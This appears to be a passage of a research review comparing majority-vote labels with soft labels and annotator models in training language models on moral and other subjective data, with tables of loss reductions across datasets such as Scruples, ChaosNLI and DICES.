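Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side on questions with two reasonable answers, such as a choice between individual freedom and loyalty to a group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, and with more training they became worse at giving the other side's answer even when told to. This shows that training can narrow a model's answers to one side. But every label in the main experiments favoured the same side, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of taking a majority vote among people who disagree. Dierking and colleagues also say that their setup does not represent deployed models.

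Several methods preserve disagreement in preference training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Distributional Preference Learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a set of reward models whose combined choices match the share of raters who prefer each response. Dierking and colleagues propose a penalty, applied to the chatbot itself, that keeps the mix of views in its answers close to a target the developer chooses. In a preliminary test, the penalty moved the mix closer to the target while the chatbot still learned to favour the rewarded side on a different value.

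*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared training on majority votes with training on individual ratings. Keeping all the ratings reduced the toxicity of the model's responses about 53% more than majority voting did. This suggests that the minority ratings contained useful information, but the experiment did not measure how varied the model's moral verdicts were. To find out whether majority labels make those verdicts less varied, researchers would need to train two copies of one base model on the same moral data, one on the majority labels and the other on every vote, with everything else equal. No one appears to have published that comparison for a general-purpose language model.

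## Whether moral data gain more than other subjective data

Published results do not show that moral data gain more from label distributions than other subjective data. In comparisons of soft labels with majority labels, the gains are smallest on moral verdicts, but the experiments differ in so many ways that the moral subject matter may not be the reason. In studies that applied one method to both moral and non-moral labels, the gains were about equal, or which labels gained more depended on the score used.

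### Excess loss on a common scale

Cross-entropy scores are not comparable across datasets, because the lowest possible score varies. Excess loss allows for this by subtracting that floor:

excess loss = cross-entropy − floor.

If the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the votes, the excess loss is the KL divergence. The table shows how much soft labels reduced this excess in the experiments by Lourie and colleagues (with RoBERTa), Singh and colleagues, and Kohli.

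| Dataset | Votes per item | Excess loss, majority labels | Excess loss, soft labels | Difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples anecdotes (moral verdicts) | median 8 | 0.308 | 0.292 | 0.016 | 5% |
| Scruples Dilemmas (moral verdicts) | 5 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.008 | 10% |
| ChaosNLI, fixed embeddings (inference) | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.048 | 13% |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.069 | 16% |
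| CIFAR-10H, selected (photographs) | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 0.190 | 32% |
| ChaosNLI, whole network retrained (inference) | 100 | 0.226 | 0.136 | 0.090 | 40% |
| DICES-990 (chatbot safety) | at least 58 | 0.323 | 0.054 | 0.269 | 83% |

The two reductions on moral verdicts are the smallest, but this does not prove that moral data gain less. The experiments differed in model, text length, number of votes, and how the baseline was calibrated and the floor estimated. The result also depends on what counts as moral. Chatbot safety is a morally loaded label, and including it puts moral data at both ends of the table.

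### Which of these differences matter

The floor matters least. It is the BEST estimate for Scruples and the entropy of the observed votes for the other datasets. If the five votes per pair in Dilemmas have an entropy of about 0.39, as estimated earlier, using that as the floor would lower the reduction on Dilemmas from 10% to 4%. The choice of floor doesn't affect the difference column, because subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels it out. The differences are also smallest on Scruples, although on Dilemmas the majority-trained model's score could have improved by only 0.083.

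Calibration explains another part of the gap. Lourie and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every model before scoring it, but Singh and colleagues did not. Kohli rescaled the majority-trained model but apparently chose the temperature to fit majority labels, not vote shares, and the model's KL divergence fell only from 0.226 to 0.212. Kohli's best model with smoothed labels, rescaled to fit the vote shares, is a tougher baseline. The soft-label model, rescaled the same way, had a KL divergence 21% lower than that baseline. That reduction is about half the figure in the table but still twice the reduction on Dilemmas.

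The number of votes per item affects both soft labels and the majority labels they are compared with. The moral datasets described so far typically have three to eight votes per item, well below the 20 to 50 at which the entropy correlation of Kohli's models settled. KL divergence improves with fewer votes, and soft labels from five votes still reduced it by 36% on ChaosNLI. But Kohli's majority labels always came from all 100 votes, and majority labels from a large panel make a worse baseline than those from a small one.

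This is because majority-vote training overstates the majority's share more as the panel grows. The next table gives the resulting KL divergence for a large group of similar yes-or-no items, without temperature scaling. Soft labels would reduce each figure to zero.

| Share of people who say yes | Majority labels from 5 votes | Majority labels from 11 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.015 | 0.057 |
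| 80% | 0.117 | 0.400 |
| 90% | 0.159 | 0.488 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Soft labels have the most room to improve on majority-vote labels when opinion is lopsided but not unanimous, and when many people voted. A set of evenly balanced dilemmas with five votes each is therefore unlikely to show a large gain, even if the annotators disagree deeply and sincerely.

How much soft labels help also depends on the difficulty of the texts. Kohli split the squared error between predicted and actual vote shares into calibration error and error from real differences between items that the model fails to detect. Soft labels reduced the calibration error by 85%, from 0.033 to 0.005, but reduced the error from undetected differences by only 13%, from 0.087 to 0.076. If the texts are too difficult for a model, undetected differences make up most of its error, and changing the training target can remove only a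 small share. The Scruples results fit this account. The RoBERTa model trained on majority labels captured much less of the predictable variation on the long anecdotes than on the short pairs of actions, and soft labels helped less on the anecdotes.

### One method on moral sentiment and hate speech

Studies that run the same method on moral and non-moral labels avoid some of these problems. *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024) compares the Brexit tweets with a new dataset of 2,000 Reddit posts, the Moral Foundations Subjective Corpus. The same 24 undergraduates at a private American university labeled every post for whether it expressed moral sentiment, so the labels record moral content rather than verdicts. In one post, a British expatriate praises a speech as unifying, and four of the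 six annotators shown saw moral sentiment in it. Agreement was low on both datasets, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 for moral sentiment and 0.34 for hate speech.

The method is meant to save money on annotation. A few annotators label everything, and a model is trained on their labels with a separate output for each annotator. The method then adapts this model to each remaining annotator using 16 to 128 of that person's labels. The baseline is a multi-task model trained on everyone's labels, and the score is the average F1 across annotators.

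The best reported gains over the full baseline were larger for hate speech than for moral sentiment with all three language models. Hate speech gained 4.3 points and moral sentiment 2.2 with RoBERTa-base, 3.8 and 2.0 with RoBERTa-large, and 3.3 and 0.3 with Llama 3 8B.

Most of this difference comes from how the researchers picked the examples for each new annotator. The best hate-speech results used equal numbers of tweets the new annotator had called hateful and tweets the annotator had called harmless. Golazizian and colleagues call this method an oracle, since a real project could not know those labels before collecting them. With randomly chosen examples, the gains are nearly the same. The table shows the best RoBERTa-base result for each label, including two from the paper's appendix, for the moral concern "care" on the same Reddit posts and for hate speech on Gab.

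| Label | Baseline F1, all labels | Best F1, random examples | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral sentiment (Reddit) | 0.776 | 0.798 | 2.2 |
| Care (Reddit) | 0.469 | 0.490 | 2.1 |
| Hate speech (Brexit) | 0.431 | 0.457 | 2.6 |
| Hate speech (Gab) | 0.451 | 0.475 | 2.4 |

The differences between these gains are too small to interpret, especially since each gain comes from the best of twelve settings and the Brexit baseline varied by about 1.4 points between runs. Balanced examples probably helped on the Brexit tweets because annotators called only 13% of them hateful, so a random sample of 128 tweets would include about 16 hateful ones. The Reddit labels were more balanced, with 64% positive.

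The moral-sentiment scores may also be little or no better than those of a model that labels every post moral. If F1 was computed for the positive class, as the low hate-speech scores suggest, such a model would score up to 0.78. The baseline scored no higher, and the best adapted model scored only about two points above that.

A bigger limitation is that the baseline already keeps every annotator's labels, so the experiment compares two ways of modelling individual annotators. It does not measure what either dataset would lose under majority voting.

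### Choosing who labels what

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, also covered moral and non-moral labels. In active learning, a program chooses which items people should label next. Their version also chooses the annotator, for example someone who often gives the rarest label so far. They trained TinyBERT, a small language model, on soft labels throughout, and counted how many annotations it needed to reach its best score.

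| Label | Votes per item | Largest saving in annotations | Divergence, all annotations | Best divergence, chosen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 73 | 38% | 0.105 | 0.098 |
| Care (moral tweets) | 4 | 6% | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| Dehumanising language (social media comments) | 3 | 63% | 0.075 | 0.079 |

Divergence here is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators' distribution. The moral label allowed the smallest saving, and no selective method matched the score from using all the annotations. van der Meer and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of annotators per tweet, which gives the program few to choose from. That explanation is plausible for the comparison with DICES, but on dehumanising language, ordinary active learning saved about as much without choosing annotators, so the large saving there had some other cause.

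The moral label appears to gain more when the score is the average F1 for individual annotators. Choosing annotators raised this score from 51.2 to 61.6 on care, compared with 37.1 to 44.2 on chatbot safety. However, a version that selected tweets at random, collected every vote on them and used 99.8% of the annotations reached 58.6 on care. Most of the apparent gain must therefore come from something other than choosing annotators, perhaps training in rounds and keeping the best model.

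This study has no majority-label baseline either. It shows how cheaply researchers can collect soft labels for each task, but not how much those labels help.

### Predicting which items divide people

Wan and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa model to predict the amount of disagreement in five datasets, two of them moral. The model had its lowest error on one moral dataset, Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms, and its highest on the other, Dilemmas, although the Dilemmas figure is implausible for the reason given earlier.

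Annotators also answered different questions in the two datasets. In Dilemmas they gave a verdict, whereas for the Social Chemistry labels they estimated how many people would agree with a rule. For "It's okay to have abortion", three of five annotators answered that the rule was controversial. A strong supporter and a strong opponent of abortion rights could both give that answer. Disagreement in these labels is about public opinion, so predicting it well is only weak evidence that a model can predict divided verdicts.

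In another version of the test, the model only had to classify each item as contested or uncontested. It classified every item in both moral datasets as uncontested and scored an F1 of zero. The training had failed, so this score isn't evidence that moral disagreement is hard to predict. The reported error implies that about 90% of the Social Chemistry items were contested, so a model that classified every item as contested would have had an F1 of about 0.95 on that dataset.

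Wan and colleagues also added annotators' demographics for the two datasets that had them. Giving the model one annotator's details at a time cut the squared error by 84% on Social Chemistry (from 0.056 to 0.009) and by 62% on offensiveness (from 0.086 to 0.033). The larger cut on Social Chemistry is weak evidence that moral data gain more, because the demographic information cannot explain the improvement. Listing all the annotators' details together includes everything that one person's details do, yet it did not reduce the error on either dataset. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the one-at-a-time format repeats each text once per annotator. If copies of the same text ended up in both the training and test data, the model could have memorised the answer.

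### Does the gain follow the amount of disagreement?

Of the three datasets in Singh and colleagues' study, the photographs had the largest reduction in KL divergence from soft labels, although their annotators disagreed least. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average entropy of the votes was 0.24 on the photographs, 0.59 on ChaosNLI and 0.62 on POPQUORN. If soft labels help because they preserve disagreement, the photographs should have gained least. But three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and the photographs also had more classes and a different pretrained network.

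Within a single dataset, ChaosNLI, soft labels helped more where annotators disagreed more, as expected. They reduced KL divergence more than three times as much on Kohli's most divided third of sentence pairs as on the least divided third.

Both results are compatible with the earlier calculation. The gain depends on how far majority training overstates the majority's share, which varies with the number of votes and the exact split as well as the entropy. A fair comparison between moral and other labels would therefore have to match the datasets on vote shares and panel size, not only on average agreement.

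Disagreement can also make a method harder to apply. Van der Meer and colleagues found that for loyalty, the most disputed of their moral labels, training on all the annotations gave the best results for the annotators whose labels were predicted worst. They conclude that each item needs more annotators when people's answers vary more.

### Stability, rare classes and label format

People's consistency should matter more for annotator models than for soft-label training, because a model of individuals can learn only the stable differences between them. Xu and Jurgens separate systematic from random variation in their survey for this reason. In the retests described earlier, people changing their own answers explained less of the disagreement on controversial kidney choices than on offensiveness. Annotator models should therefore gain more on such moral verdicts than on offensiveness. Nobody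 appears to have tested this by training annotator models on two such datasets with retests.

Golazizian and colleagues' corpus could support a partial test for moral-content labels, because its annotators recorded whether they were confident, somewhat confident or not confident in each label. Researchers could check whether labels that differ from the majority are easier to predict when the annotator was confident.

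Class imbalance can produce differences in gain that look like effects of moral content. Soft labels improved KL divergence most on DICES, and Kohli lists class balance among the differences between that dataset and ChaosNLI. In Golazizian and colleagues' results, most of the hate-speech advantage came from choosing balanced examples. Imbalance may also explain the larger gains that Ren and colleagues found for authority and purity. Across their ten virtue and vice labels, the correlation between the text-only model's F1 and the gain from modelling annotators is −0.88, so labels that started low tended to gain most. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a low starting score leaves more room to improve and is also used to calculate the gain. But the correlation means that the pattern across foundations could arise without any special property of the more contested ones. Gains can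 also differ between the virtue and vice labels of one foundation, as with 7.1 points for "care" and 13.7 for "harm".

Label format may also explain differences in gain. Xu and Jurgens report that finer rating scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels, and that ratings and pairwise choices capture related but distinct judgments. In van der Meer and colleagues' study, annotators rated dehumanising language on a five-point scale but marked care only as present or absent. Within Scruples, the reduction with RoBERTa was twice as large for a choice between two short actions as for a five-way verdict on a long story. Both tasks involve moral verdicts and come from the same research project, so task format and length can change the gain by a factor of two even when the subject stays the same.

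### Testing for an effect of moral content

If moral content itself increases the gain, the increase should remain after researchers match the items, annotators, number of votes, format and vote shares. None of the studies above matches all of these. In the closest comparison, the same people judged the same posts for moral sentiment and for care, and the gains were almost identical, but both labels are moral.

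The Moral Foundations Subjective Corpus would be a good starting point for a better test. Its 24 votes per post fall within the range where Kohli's entropy correlation stabilized, and researchers could train on its majority labels and soft labels without collecting new data. To isolate the effect of moral content, they could ask the same annotators a non-moral yes-or-no question about the same posts, such as whether the writer is being ironic.

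The result would apply to moral-content labels but might not hold for hate speech or verdicts. A test on verdicts would need annotators to judge the conduct in a set of stories and answer a non-moral question about the same stories, with about 20 votes on each.
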